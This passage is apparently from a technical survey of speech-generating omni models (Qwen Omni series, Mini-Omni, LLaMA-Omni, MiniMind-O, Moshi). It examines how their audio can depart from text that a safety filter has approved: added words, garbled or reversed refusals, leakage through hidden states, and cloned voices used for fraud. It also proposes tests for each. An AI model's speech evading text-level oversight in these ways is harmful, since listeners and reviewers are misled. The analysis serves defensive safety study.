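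When an application blocks a reply, it should save the replacement in the conversation history instead of the original. The Talker's context includes text from earlier turns, so keeping the original could pass the blocked words to the Talker on the next turn.

### Inputs that a text filter does not cover

Even with a perfect filter, the Talker has other inputs it could use. The table lists what each input could contribute if the Talker misused it, though some of the effects in the last column are intended.

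| Input | Words it could add | Effect on tone or voice |
|---|---|---|
| User's audio | Words from the spoken question | The user's mood, accent or timbre |
| Images and video | Names on a label or sign | A mood that matches the scene |
| Conversation history | Names and facts from earlier turns | A tone carried over from an earlier topic |
| Talker's system prompt | Words from its instructions | The voice and manner as a whole |

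As in Qwen2.5-Omni, typed words are probably the easiest for the Talker to add by mistake, because it receives them as plain embeddings. Words from the user's audio are harder, because the Talker would first have to extract them from a Thinker vector. Training on speech with multimodal context could teach it to do this, but only if doing so helped it predict the recorded speech. The Talker seems even less likely to add a product name from a video frame.

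Qwen Team does want the context to affect tone and voice. When translating, the Talker should keep the speaker's voice. If a user plays a recording of another person and asks for a translation, the intended output is new sentences in that person's voice. A text filter could find nothing wrong with the translation, but it couldn't detect whose voice was used.

The text may also contain no sign of tone. In its usage guide for Qwen3-Omni, Qwen (2025) recommends a system prompt for voice and video calls that tells the Thinker to write only the words the user should hear, without descriptions of emotion or symbols that indicate tone. Qwen's reason is sensible, since text that is hard to vocalize makes the Talker less stable. But a reviewer who reads the resulting text can't tell whether the Talker will sound sincere or mocking. Developers also choose one of three voices in a setting separate from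 the text.

A text filter doesn't change anything in the table. To catch added words, a developer would also have to check a transcript of the audio, which would add delay. To check tone, they would have to analyze the audio itself.

### Training the two modules

Qwen3-Omni's Thinker first goes through light supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then distillation, which trains it to match larger teacher models. Distillation starts with answers the teachers generated. The Thinker then generates its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

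Reinforcement learning comes last, with a method called GSPO (group sequence policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each answer $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and training compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two get $A_i = 1$ and the last two get $-1$. Training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely, and it limits the size of this change for each answer as a whole. For open-ended tasks, Qwen3 assigns the reward, or Qwen2.5-VL if the question is about an image. The judge model also receives a reference answer when one is available.

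All of these stages act on text. Some could teach the Thinker content preferences, because a teacher that refuses dangerous requests will pass on its refusals if the training prompts include such requests, and a judge can give harmful answers lower scores. Qwen Team mentions no safety data in its training section, so readers can't tell how much of the Thinker's caution came from these stages and how much came from the Qwen3 text model that supplied its starting weights.

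The Talker is trained first on hundreds of millions of speech samples with multimodal context, and then on a cleaner set that reduces the hallucinations caused by noise in the first. It is then trained with DPO on pairs of multilingual speech samples and fine-tuned on particular voices. The Qwen2.5-Omni report lists word error rate and pause errors as its criteria for ranking recordings. The training section of the Qwen3-Omni report gives the purpose of the pairs but not the ranking criteria. If recordings were ranked by accuracy, DPO penalizes added words, but if they were ranked by naturalness, a fluent recording with an extra word might have been preferred.

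For Qwen3.5-Omni, which followed in April 2026, Qwen Team trained specialist teachers for text, vision and audio and distilled them into one Thinker. That model still answered spoken questions less well than typed ones. To close the gap, the team took questions it had in both forms, had the model answer the typed version, and used that answer as the training target for the spoken version. If the questions included dangerous ones, this could also teach the model to refuse spoken requests that it refuses when typed. In a final stage, the team used reinforcement learning on long conversations, where the model had switched languages unprompted, changed persona or lost track of its instructions.

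Qwen Team trained the new Talker on more than 20 million hours of speech. The first training stage for Qwen3-Omni had aimed for "a simple monotonic mapping" from context to speech. To take the new Talker beyond that, the team added tasks such as instruction-following speech generation. Later stages extended its context to 64,000 tokens, applied DPO to human-annotated pairs, and used GSPO with rule-based rewards.

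Training on instructions encourages the Talker to use the conversation more. If the user asks for a whisper, the recording should be whispered even if the answer's text doesn't mention it. Most such examples presumably teach the Talker to take its manner of speaking from the context and its words from the text. But if the user asks it to "say it twice", and the Thinker writes the sentence once while the recording contains it twice, the Talker learns that the user's instructions can change the words too.

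GSPO could have the opposite effect if one of its rules scored word error, because the penalty would apply to the Talker's own output, but Qwen Team does not list the rules. Neither training section mentions harmful requests or recordings of refusals to dangerous questions. The team tested both models on spoken requests they should refuse, but it scored the written answers.

### "London" and "lender"

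The Talker read text aloud more accurately after the change. On Seed-TTS-eval, Qwen reports word error rates of 1.07% in Chinese and 1.39% in English for Qwen3-Omni, compared with 1.42% and 2.33% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The newer model also differs in size, data and codec, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing the hidden states. But the result suggests that a Talker doesn't need them to read a sentence correctly.

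Results on the same page hint that other inputs can affect the words. For Chinese text read in a foreign speaker's voice, the error rate was 5.37% with an English voice sample, 3.32% with a Japanese one and 0.99% with a Korean one. If the sentences were equally hard, the voice sample caused the difference, even though the Talker is supposed to say the same words whichever sample it is given.

Very short answers went much worse. vLLM's *[Bug] Qwen3-Omni talker garbles one-word answers* (2026), a public issue report written with Anthropic's Claude Code, describes 30 requests for the capital of the UK in one word. A small speech recognizer found no "London" in nine of the recordings. Two other recognizers then checked those nine, one of them transcribing speech sounds without guessing at words. One recording was correct, four had slurred or altered sounds, and four were clearly something else,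 heard as "long din", "one day", "long time" and "lender".

Clear errors occurred in 13% of requests, or 27% if the slurred recordings are counted. With only 30 requests, the true rate of clear errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. The bad recordings were fluent and free of noise, so a listener would have no cue that anything had gone wrong. The entry attributes the errors to random sampling. The Talker ran at a temperature of 0.9, which lets it pick less likely codes fairly often, and a one-word answer gives it little surrounding speech to guide its choice.

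This is the simplest kind of unapproved speech. A text filter would pass "London", but the user would hear "lender". The errors don't appear to come from the prompt, since most of the substitutes sound like the right answer. A leak from the prompt is still worth testing for, as three of the eight bad recordings began with a "w" sound, including "one day", and the prompt contained "one word". Coincidence is the simpler explanation, because in another recording the "l" became an "m".

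A tester could easily check this by changing the instruction to "Reply with just the city" and counting again. According to Hugging Face's documentation, developers can turn off random sampling for the Thinker and leave it on for the Talker, so the text should stay the same while the audio varies. If the "w" openings disappeared across several hundred recordings, words in the prompt would be affecting the speech.

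### ARIA: keeping speech in step with text

Qwen3.5-Omni changes how text enters the Talker. In Qwen3-Omni, text and speech run on parallel tracks. As in Qwen2.5-Omni, the text can end long before the speech does, and if the two fall out of alignment, the Talker may skip or repeat a word.

ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment) puts text and speech tokens into a single sequence and limits how far the speech can get ahead. Let $T$ and $S$ be the numbers of text and speech tokens in the complete item, and $T_k$ and $S_k$ the numbers among its first $k$ tokens. The rule is

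$$\frac{S_k}{T_k} \le \frac{S}{T}$$

at every point in the sequence. Suppose "Do not mix them." has five text tokens and 15 speech tokens, counting each frame as one. The overall ratio is then 3. After "Do", the sequence may contain up to three speech tokens, and after "not" up to six. One text token followed by four speech tokens would break the rule. Two text tokens followed by six speech tokens would be fine.

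A fixed pattern, such as three speech tokens after every text token, would suit some sentences and languages badly. A language whose words split into many text tokens may need only one speech token per text token. ARIA takes the ratio from each item's total text and speech token counts, which are known during training. During generation, the final length of the speech is unknown, so the Talker presumably has to rely on the pacing it learned in training.

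The rule sets a maximum for speech but no minimum, so the text can get ahead of the speech. This should help with numbers. If the tokenizer splits "1984" into four digits, a Talker that starts speaking after the first can only say "one", but one that waits for all four can say "nineteen eighty-four". Some text stays ambiguous even when the Talker has all of it. For example, a reviewer might approve "1/2" as a half, and the Talker might read it as a date.

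ARIA does not stop the Talker from adding words. If the Talker reads the five-token sentence in 15 speech tokens and then uses ten more to add a sentence about bleach, the permitted ratio of speech to text tokens rises from 3 to 5. The sequence still satisfies the rule because the limit is calculated from the item's total length, including the added speech. ARIA regulates only the order in which text and speech appear, so the Talker has to learn in training to stop when the text ends.

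### A voice supplied in the Talker's prompt

Qwen3.5-Omni also gives the Talker its own system prompt, which specifies the voice. The prompt can contain a written description, codec tokens from a recording, or both. If a user supplies a sample, the Talker can imitate that voice even if it wasn't in the training data, which is known as zero-shot voice cloning. Many older systems represent a speaker as a single vector, but Qwen Team prefers the prompt because it carries finer detail and gives more control.

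The Thinker's text doesn't determine whose voice the listener will hear. Any reasonable text filter would approve "Please send the money today," but in the voice of the listener's daughter, the sentence could be part of a fraud. Content training on the Thinker does little to prevent this, because the deception lies in the voice sample, which isn't part of the text. A service would have to check the sample instead, for example by asking for proof that the speaker consented. Qwen Team's sections on architecture and training describe how to reproduce a voice faithfully but don't mention any such check.

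A recorded sample also contains words. The codec tokens in the prompt are the same type as the Talker's output, so if the Talker lost its place, it might continue the sample's sentence or repeat part of it. Speaker fine-tuning and the preference stage should make this rare if their recordings kept to the text. Outsiders can test for this failure through Qwen Team's API for Qwen3.5-Omni, even though the API doesn't let them swap the model's internal vectors. A tester can supply a sample that contains an unusual word, ask questions whose answers don't call for that word, and listen for it in the replies.

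## Mini-Omni, LLaMA-Omni and MiniMind-O: speech predicted from hidden states

Comparing Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen3-Omni can't show what the text hidden states contributed, because too much changed between the two models. Some smaller open models offer better evidence, because their developers trained versions with one input missing. The models also differ in how closely they tie the speech to the text. Mini-Omni produces both with one network, while LLaMA-Omni and MiniMind-O have separate speech decoders.

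### Mini-Omni: one network for text and sound

*Mini-Omni* (Xie and Wu, 2024) builds a voice model on Qwen2-0.5B, a text model with half a billion parameters. The voice model was one of the first open models that could speak while still writing its answer. Its codec represents sound in seven layers of codes, so the model has eight output layers, one for text and seven for sound. At each step it chooses one token from each output layer and averages the tokens' embeddings to form its next input.

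If all eight outputs started together, the model would choose its first sounds before its first word. Xie and Wu avoid this with a delay. Text starts at step 1, the first codec layer at step 2, the second at step 3, and so on, so the code for layer $k$ of frame $f$ comes at step $f + k$. For "Do not mix them." the schedule looks like this:

| Step | Text token chosen | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 7 | Text already fixed |
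|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do | – | – | – | nothing |
| 2 | not | frame 1 | – | – | Do |
| 3 | mix | frame 2 | frame 1 | – | Do not |
| 4 | them | frame 3 | frame 2 | – | Do not mix |
| 5 | . | frame 4 | frame 3 | – | Do not mix them |
| 6 | end marker | frame 5 | frame 4 | – | whole sentence |
| 8 | padding | frame 7 | frame 6 | frame 1 | whole sentence |

The model produces its eight outputs in parallel, so a codec token cannot depend on the text token from the same step. When the model chooses codec tokens at step 3, "Do not" is fixed, but "mix" is only the most likely next word. From step 6 on, it chooses every codec token after the text sentence is complete. If the speech takes 15 frames, this includes all the codec tokens in the last 11 frames.

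The first frame is not complete until step 8, when seven text tokens are already fixed. A filter could check them before any sound plays, adding only its own running time to the delay.

The delay puts the words before the sound, but it does not limit what the sound can depend on, because the network that chooses the codec tokens also receives the user's recording and the text so far. The sound can also affect the text. The codec tokens are part of the next input, so an odd sound at step 3 can change the word the model writes at step 4.

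Training does little to teach the model to say anything other than its text. Xie and Wu made the spoken answers with a text-to-speech program, so the recordings match the written answers except where the program made mistakes. They also found that training the model to reason directly in audio often led to incoherent output. A network this small is therefore unlikely to speak a coherent answer that differs from the one it is writing. These findings are much weaker evidence about larger models.

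### Speech that follows another run's text

Xie and Wu noticed that Mini-Omni reasoned less well when it spoke, and that its spoken answers tended to be simpler. To address this, they used batch-parallel decoding, which runs the same question twice at once. One run produces only text. The other produces text and sound, but at each step the software replaces its text token with the one from the text-only run, and the speaking run continues from that token.

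With batch-parallel decoding, the words come from a text-only run that never receives codec tokens, so the sound can't affect them. This also makes text-only tests a better guide to what the model will write when it speaks. In ordinary decoding, the model might refuse a typed request when it only has to write, but write something else when it also has to speak. Even with batch-parallel decoding, a spoken question could still get a different answer from a typed one.

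But the speaking run now has to voice words it might not have chosen. Suppose the text-only run opens with "I", as in "I can't help with that", while the speaking run would have opened with "Sure". The software replaces "Sure" with "I" before the first codec token, so the speech probably starts correctly. At later steps the speaking run may still assign a high probability to compliant words, and the same network produces the codec tokens.

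This makes Mini-Omni convenient for testing. An engineer can replace the text-only run's output with any sentence, ask a question that would normally get a different answer, and transcribe the audio. Any words from the normal answer in the transcript would have come from the speaking run. Xie and Wu give sample conversations but do not report how often the speech departs from the inserted text.

### LLaMA-Omni and the choice of inputs

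*LLaMA-Omni* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) attaches a separate speech decoder to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model from Meta. The decoder receives the language model's output hidden states and no text tokens. It stretches each state over several positions and predicts either a speech unit (a kind of codec token) or a blank at each one. The software then merges repeated units and deletes the blanks, so "65, 65, blank, 27" becomes "65, 27". This method, called connectionist temporal classification, lets the decoder learn how long each word lasts without labelled word boundaries.

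A decoder like this has to infer the words from the states. The Qwen2.5-Omni team warned that this could lead to the wrong synonym, and the successor to LLaMA-Omni supplies the missing words. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMA-Omni 2*, give the decoder two vectors for each answer token: a hidden state $u_i$, resized to fit the decoder, and a text embedding $v_i$. A learned gate mixes them:

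$$g_i = \sigma(W_g[u_i; v_i] + b_g), \qquad c_i = g_i \odot u_i + (1 - g_i) \odot v_i$$

The gate $g_i$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry is 2.0 in the hidden state and 0.5 in the text embedding, a gate value of 0.1 gives 0.65, most of which comes from the embedding. As in DuplexOmni, training can reduce the hidden state's share, but here the reduction can differ for each word.

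Unlike Qwen2.5-Omni, LLaMA-Omni 2 pairs each token with the hidden state from which the language model chose it. In the earlier refusal example, the decoder would receive the embedding of "I" together with the state that gave "I" a probability of 0.70 and "Sure" 0.25. In Qwen2.5-Omni, that state stays at the last position of the prompt, and "I" is paired with a newer one. LLaMA-Omni 2 therefore sends its decoder information about the rejected opening more directly. However, its decoder has no positions for the prompt, so it cannot copy the user's words from there.

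### Error rates with one input missing

Fang and colleagues trained versions of LLaMA-Omni 2 with simpler inputs and compared transcripts of the speech with the text the model wrote. One version added the two vectors without a gate, much as Qwen2.5-Omni does, and another used only the hidden states.

They did not test text embeddings alone, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) did in *Freeze-Omni*, first training a decoder on text embeddings and then adding a module that reads the language model's hidden states. The Freeze-Omni team also tried both versions with two extra layers for processing the text embeddings. *Empathy Omni* (2025) reports a third comparison, for a decoder that combines text, hidden states and a planned sequence of emotions. The error rates below are word error rates for LLaMA-Omni 2 and Empathy Omni, and character error rates for Freeze-Omni with its loosest sampling setting.

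| System | Decoder input | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni 2 (7B) | Hidden states and text, gated | 3.26% |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 (7B) | Hidden states and text, added | 4.89% |
| LLaMA-Omni 2 (7B) | Hidden states only | 6.83% |
| Freeze-Omni | Text only | 5.03% |
| Freeze-Omni | Text and hidden states | 3.71% |
| Freeze-Omni, extra text layers | Text only | 2.94% |
| Freeze-Omni, extra text layers | Text and hidden states | 1.99% |
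| Empathy Omni | Complete fusion module | 5.61% |
| Empathy Omni | Fusion module removed | 6.42% |

The LLaMA-Omni 2 results strongly support giving the decoder the text. Without it, the error rate doubled, even though the test favored hidden states. Fang and colleagues had the language model always choose its most likely token, so each hidden state determined the next word, and the decoder could in principle have recovered every word from the states. With random sampling, the decoder would sometimes have needed a later state to tell which word the model had chosen.

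However, the training procedure favored text embeddings. The decoder had already learned to convert them to speech, and it had only one pass through the data to adapt to hidden states. This earlier training mattered more than the choice of inputs. When Fang and colleagues skipped it and started the decoder from an ordinary text model, the error rate was 10.34%.

The gate's benefit is less certain. It lowered the error rate by 1.6 percentage points on 199 instructions, but changing how much text the decoder reads and how much speech it produces at a time alone moved the rate by up to 1.1 points.

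In Freeze-Omni, giving the decoder hidden states cut errors by about a quarter without the extra text layers and by about a third with them. The extra layers alone reduced the error rate more, from 5.03% to 2.94%. A developer who wants to keep hidden states away from the decoder might therefore make up the lost accuracy by processing the text better. Part of the gain from hidden states may come from the added training, since the new module was trained on the language model's own answers and the text-only decoder was not. Training the same module on states from unrelated answers would separate the two effects.

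The Empathy Omni comparison removes several things at once, so it gives little evidence about the effect of any single input. But its listening tests are consistent with the LLaMA-Omni 2 results, since removing the text embeddings led to pronunciation errors.

A decoder more likely uses hidden states to anticipate the text, and none of this shows that it uses them to say something the text leaves out. LLaMA-Omni 2 reads three text tokens, produces 0.4 seconds of speech, and then reads three more. Information about the next word helps it pronounce the current one smoothly. *Speak While You Think* (2023) had already suggested that a language model's internal vectors might compensate for text that has not yet arrived.

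The training data supports this explanation. For LLaMA-Omni 2, a text-to-speech program read every answer in the same voice, without access to the question. The recordings therefore satisfy $I(a; x \mid y) = 0$, so once the decoder has the whole text, the prompt cannot help it predict the sound. Fang and colleagues accordingly note the limitation that the model cannot adapt its emotion or pace to the user. Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker, by contrast, was trained to match its delivery to the context.

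### The same sentence from a different task

A speech decoder can depend on the prompt even when this doesn't improve its output. In *Speech-Omni-Lite*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a speech generator that receives only hidden states from a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed. They first trained it on states the model computed while transcribing recordings. The generator reliably reproduced the transcribed sentences but failed when the model was answering questions. Tao and colleagues suggest that the hidden states differ between the two tasks even when the text is the same.

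If they are right, this is a rough version of the swap test, with the text held nearly constant and the task changed. The generator depended on more than the words, although the result was bad speech, not a leaked answer. The team gives no error rate for the failure and did not isolate its cause.

The same weakness could affect refusals. A decoder trained almost entirely on helpful answers might receive unfamiliar hidden states when the language model refuses a dangerous request. It could garble the refusal, and losing the end of "can't" would reverse the refusal's meaning. Tao and colleagues fixed their problem by having another language model write a question for each transcript, which turned recorded sentences into about 1.45 million answers. Developers could similarly add recorded refusals to dangerous questions to the training data.

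Access to the text does not guarantee accurate speech either. When Tao and colleagues tested complete systems on four sets of questions, the average word error rate was 2.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 4.9% for LLaMA-Omni 2 and 41.2% for Freeze-Omni, although all three decoders receive both text and hidden states. Freeze-Omni's much lower rates in the table come from a test of its decoder alone, so something else in the complete system must account for most of the difference, possibly answers that were cut short.

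### MiniMind-O: a model small enough to retrain

MiniMind-O, released in May 2026, has about 0.1 billion parameters. Gong (2026), in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report*, describes a Thinker with eight layers and a separate Talker with four. The Talker receives a hidden state from about halfway through the Thinker, together with the codec tokens it has already produced. Its input at step $t$ is roughly

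$$s_t = \alpha W_b b_t + \beta W_c c_t$$

where $b_t$ is the Thinker's middle-layer state, $c_t$ represents the earlier codec tokens, $W_b$ and $W_c$ are learned projections, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned scales.

The Talker gets no separate text embedding, so the middle-layer state has to carry both the word and its context. Training therefore cannot simply teach the Talker to ignore that state, as it can in LLaMA-Omni 2. But the Thinker computes the state after it takes the sampled word as input, so the Talker does not have to predict which word was sampled.

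Gong chose a middle layer because the embedding contains too little context and the top layer is too specialized in predicting the next token. For example, a Mandarin character that can be pronounced "de" or "di" has the same embedding in both cases. Gong reports that taking the state from too deep in the Thinker raised the Talker's error rate, but does not give the figures.

Using hidden states from a middle layer probably changes what could leak. They should contain less information about the second most likely next word, which is mostly determined in later layers, and may contain more about the request itself. In the 2024 study of refusal in text models, Arditi and colleagues also found their refusal direction before the top layer. A Thinker this small may not represent harmfulness in the same way, so this would need testing.

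To measure text-speech consistency, Gong transcribes the Talker's audio with a speech recognizer and compares the transcript with the Thinker's own text. The score is the character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts characters. Gong used it to compare Talkers of different widths, where width is the number of entries in each internal vector:

| Talker width | Standard model | Mixture-of-experts model |
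|---|---|---|
| 768 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 512 | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| 384 | 27.7% | 32.8% |

On average, speech from narrower Talkers matched the text less closely. A small Talker may therefore read a refusal less accurately, which complicates the idea that it is safer because it can't reconstruct a refused answer. The results were irregular, though. On short answers, the mixture-of-experts model had 7.1% errors at width 512 and 20.8% at width 768, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

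Gong also ran MiniMind-O beside Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2, a successor that added images and let the user interrupt. Each model answered the same 20 English questions in one short sentence:

| Model | Parameters | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 0.5 billion | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 0.5 billion | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| MiniMind-O | 0.1 billion | 9.6% | 9.7% |

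One question, about the speed of light, accounts for most of the gap. MiniMind-O's character error rate on it was 141%, which Gong attributes mainly to formatting, since the text had "299,792,458" and the recognizer may have written the number out in words. Without that question, the average error rates are 1.1% for Mini-Omni, 1.9% for Mini-Omni2 and 2.7% for MiniMind-O. The same answer accounts for about 97% of the errors in the group of 16- to 30-word answers, which weakens Gong's conclusion that MiniMind-O does worst on answers of that length.

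Added speech can also push the score above 100%, as in the earlier example of a refusal followed by forbidden instructions, so a tester has to read the transcript or listen to the recording.

### Experiments that an open model allows

Gong released the code, the trained weights and the main training data. Full training takes less than four hours on one workstation with four consumer graphics cards. So researchers can change what the Talker receives or learns from, retrain it, and compare the results, which outsiders cannot do with the Qwen models.

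For example, a researcher could train one version with the middle-layer state and another with the plain token embedding, using the same data. Any difference in leaked words would then come from the hidden state, apart from chance variation between runs. Another experiment could test the concern about faulty transcripts raised for Qwen2.5-Omni. The researcher would alter 1% of the training examples so that the recording contained a word from the question that the transcript lacked, then measure how often the retrained Talker copied such words.

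MiniMind-O lacks the knowledge to give dangerous answers, but a researcher could test it with an invented secret instead. They could train the Thinker on the fact that a fictional vault opens with the word "marigold", then train it to refuse in text to reveal the word, and listen for "marigold" in the audio. If none of 300 recorded refusals contained the word, the true rate at which spoken refusals reveal it would probably be below 1%.

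A leak would show that the failure is possible with this kind of decoder, but finding no leak would be less informative, because a larger Talker might extract information that this one cannot. Ordinary mistakes also make small effects hard to detect, so it helps to use a secret word that the Talker is unlikely to produce by accident.

### Preference training with shared and separate decoders

Suppose developers train each model to refuse dangerous requests, using a preference loss computed only on the text. In Mini-Omni, text and speech share 24 layers, and six more layers serve speech. This training changes the shared layers, which changes the vectors from which the model computes its codec tokens. The sound can therefore change even when the text stays the same. DPO's comparison with a reference model does not prevent this, because it covers only the text tokens.

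The change could be harmless or even useful, since stronger internal signals for refusal might make the voice firmer, but it could also make the pronunciation worse. Developers can test this by inserting the same sentences into the text stream before and after training and comparing the recordings.

Training the Thinker does not change the weights of a separate decoder. If the decoder receives only text embeddings and those stay fixed, its speech for a given sentence stays the same, and the training affects the audio only by changing what the Thinker writes. Xie and colleagues chose this arrangement for Mini-Omni-Reasoner, a later model in the Mini-Omni line. They froze the Thinker after training it and trained the Talker separately on the Thinker's response tokens. The decoders of LLaMA-Omni, LLaMA-Omni 2 and MiniMind-O also receive hidden states, which can differ for the same sentence after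 the Thinker is trained.

The published accounts describe little content-preference training:

| System | Starting text model | Content training | What a text-only preference loss would change for a fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | Qwen2-0.5B | Supervised fine-tuning, partly on preference data | The shared weights that also produce sound |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Inherited from the text model | The decoder's only input |
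| LLaMA-Omni 2 | Qwen2.5-Instruct models | Inherited from the text models | The hidden-state half of the input |
| MiniMind-O | MiniMind | Supervised fine-tuning only | The middle-layer states |

Mini-Omni's final fine-tuning data includes 367,000 items from a collection that Anthropic published for preference training. Each prompt in the collection has a preferred and a rejected answer. Xie and Wu describe no preference loss, so they apparently used the answers as ordinary examples to imitate. They don't say whether they left out the rejected ones. If they kept them, the model may have learned to give some of the answers that the collection was meant to discourage.

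Further training could have weakened the refusals that both LLaMA-Omni models inherited. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-Omni 2's language model on 200,000 synthetic dialogues before training the decoder on that model's hidden states. Freeze-Omni avoids this risk by leaving its text model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, unchanged. Tao and colleagues argue that a frozen model keeps its existing safety training. Freezing protects what the model writes, but the speech from their own system differed from its text by 18.5% of words on average.

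MiniMind-O would allow a cleaner comparison. Its Talker takes its input from the middle of the Thinker, so changes to the layers above that point can affect the Talker only through the words the Thinker produces. A researcher could freeze the token embeddings and the lower layers and train refusals into the upper layers alone. For any fixed prompt and answer, the Talker would then receive the same vectors as before. Comparing this model with a second copy, trained with all the Thinker's layers free to change, would show how much the altered hidden states affect the speech.

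## Moshi: an internal text stream that leads the audio

The models covered so far wait for the user to finish before they answer. Moshi, released in 2024 by the Paris research lab Kyutai, is full-duplex, meaning it listens all the time and can speak while the user is speaking. As it speaks, it also writes a text version of its speech, which Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues call an inner monologue (*Moshi*, 2024). The text comes a fraction of a step before the matching sound. Moshi is useful here because later teams trained it with preference and reward losses on the text tokens alone, and one of them measured how well the speech matched the text before and after that training.

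### What happens in 80 milliseconds

Moshi divides time into 80-millisecond steps of 17 tokens each: one text token, eight codec tokens for Moshi's speech, and eight for the user's. The first token in each group of eight is a semantic token, which mainly identifies the speech sounds. The other seven are acoustic tokens, which add the voice and finer detail.

Two networks produce these tokens. The large one, called the Temporal Transformer, has 7 billion parameters and started out as a text model. It runs once per step and computes a hidden state $z_s$ from all the tokens of earlier steps. A linear layer turns $z_s$ into probabilities for the text token. The small one, the Depth Transformer, then predicts the codec tokens one after another, so it is Moshi's speech decoder. With $w_s$ for the text token and $c_{s,k}$ for the $k$-th codec token of the step,

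$$w_s \sim p(w \mid z_s), \qquad c_{s,k} \sim p(c \mid z_s, w_s, c_{s,1}, \dots, c_{s,k-1})$$

In "Do not mix them.", the word "mix" might begin at the sixth step. The acoustic tokens run one step behind the semantic ones because Défossez and colleagues found that this delay improved the speech.

| Order | Token chosen in step 6 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text: "mix" | $z_6$ |
| 2 | Semantic token for frame 6 | $z_6$ and "mix" |
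| 3 | First acoustic token for frame 5 | $z_6$, "mix" and the semantic token |
| 4–9 | Other acoustic tokens for frame 5 | $z_6$, "mix" and all the codec tokens above |

The eight tokens for the user come from the microphone. The Temporal Transformer then reads all 17 tokens and computes $z_7$.

The speech decoder therefore directly receives both the sampled word and the hidden state from which the model chose it. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which adapts Moshi to Hindi, confirms that text enters both transformers. Its developers had to reset the text embeddings in each when they replaced the text vocabulary.

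The earlier refusal example, with its two probabilities swapped, shows how these inputs could conflict. The hidden state $z_s$ now gives "Sure" 0.70 and "I" 0.25, but the software draws "I". Consider a simplified decoder that adds its two inputs and chooses between only two semantic tokens, one for the start of each word. The hidden state puts "Sure" ahead by 1.03, the gap calculated earlier. If the decoder has learned to give the sampled word a weight of 6, "I" leads by 4.97, and the decoder still picks the token for "Sure" in 0.7% of draws. With a weight of 2, it does so in 27%. The real decoder has six layers and doesn't simply add its inputs, but it also learns how strongly the text controls its output, because the architecture doesn't fix this.

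Speech takes more steps than text, so Moshi fills the gaps in the text stream with padding tokens and marks the end of each gap with a special token. In English conversation, padding makes up about 65% of the stream, so at most steps the decoder has no word to follow. If "Do not mix them." lasts 15 steps, ten of them contain padding. During those steps, the decoder has to use $z_s$ to determine whether to finish "mix", pause, or stay silent. As in MiniMind-O, the decoder therefore needs the hidden state. That state also reflects the user's audio, which Moshi receives as the same kind of codec tokens it produces.

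A text filter would also get almost no warning. Frame 6 is complete once step 7 supplies its acoustic tokens, and by then the model has chosen only one more text token, which may be padding. Mini-Omni, by contrast, has chosen seven text tokens by the time its first frame is ready. A filter for Moshi could check whole sentences only by adding a delay, and Moshi is designed to reply within about 200 milliseconds.

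### The same model as recognizer and synthesizer

In the standard arrangement, text and speech take turns. Leaving out the user's audio and the acoustic delay, the probability of a whole reply is

$$p(w, c) = \prod_s p(w_s \mid w_{<s}, c_{<s})\; p(c_s \mid w_{\le s}, c_{<s})$$

Each sound can depend on the current word, and each word on earlier sounds. Défossez and colleagues changed the balance between these two dependencies by shifting one stream in time relative to the other.

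Moshi's developers made a speech synthesizer by delaying the audio by two seconds, or 25 steps. They supplied the text and let the model choose only the codec tokens, so the decoder's inputs covered the next two seconds of words. They made a speech recognizer by delaying the text by two seconds instead, supplying the codec tokens of a real recording, and keeping only the text that the model predicted. The architecture, loss and training data stayed the same.

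On LibriSpeech, a set of recorded audiobooks, the synthesizer had a word error rate of 4.7% and the recognizer 5.7%, compared with 1.8% and 3.6% for specialized synthesizers and recognizers of the time. *Look Less, Hear Better* (2026) describes a later recognizer that is built the same way and takes the delay as an input. It was trained with delays that varied between recordings, so one model can work at any delay in the range.

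The two streams are closely coupled, but either can lead. Whichever comes first determines the content, and the other learns to match it. Moshi's text is only a fraction of a step ahead, which puts it close to the midpoint between text leading and audio leading. If the decoder starts a wrong word, the text stream can follow it on the next step. The text would then match a transcript of the audio even though the text had not been in control. Someone reading the text could find the problem this way, but too late to stop it.

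Some of the training also taught the model to speak without being led by text. In the first stage on audio, Kyutai hid the text tokens 30% of the time and varied the delay at random, so the text ran as much as 0.6 seconds ahead of or behind the sound. Later stages fixed the delay at zero. A version trained without the text stream could still talk, but transcripts of its speech were about a third as long and less fluent.

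Kyutai produced the text in the training data by running Whisper, a speech recognizer, on 7 million hours of audio, so the concern about faulty transcripts raised for Qwen2.5-Omni applies here too. The final stage used synthetic conversations whose speech was generated from a written script, which should have strengthened the text's control over the audio.

### Safety tests in 2024

Moshi's first safety training was supervised. Kyutai generated conversations in which the user asked unethical or explicit questions and Moshi refused, and included them in the final stage of training. The team then tested Moshi on ALERT, a benchmark of prompts about subjects such as hate, weapons, drugs and self-harm. Moshi scored 83.05, compared with 99.18 for GPT-4 and 75.45 for Mistral's open model.

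Défossez and colleagues note that the test scored only the text, explaining that irony and tone make it hard to compare a voice model with text models. The score is therefore not direct evidence about the audio. The team did separately test whether Moshi kept its own voice. They generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and a second synthetic speaker, and used a speaker-verification model to compare each later segment of Moshi's speech with each speaker's first turn. The voice was closer to Moshi's own in 98.7% of segments and closer to the other speaker's in the remaining 133 (1.3%).

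Some of those 133 are probably mistakes by the verification model, but Moshi receives the input it would need to imitate a user. Kyutai's only safeguard was to use one actor's voice for Moshi throughout the final training stage.

### Preference pairs from live conversations

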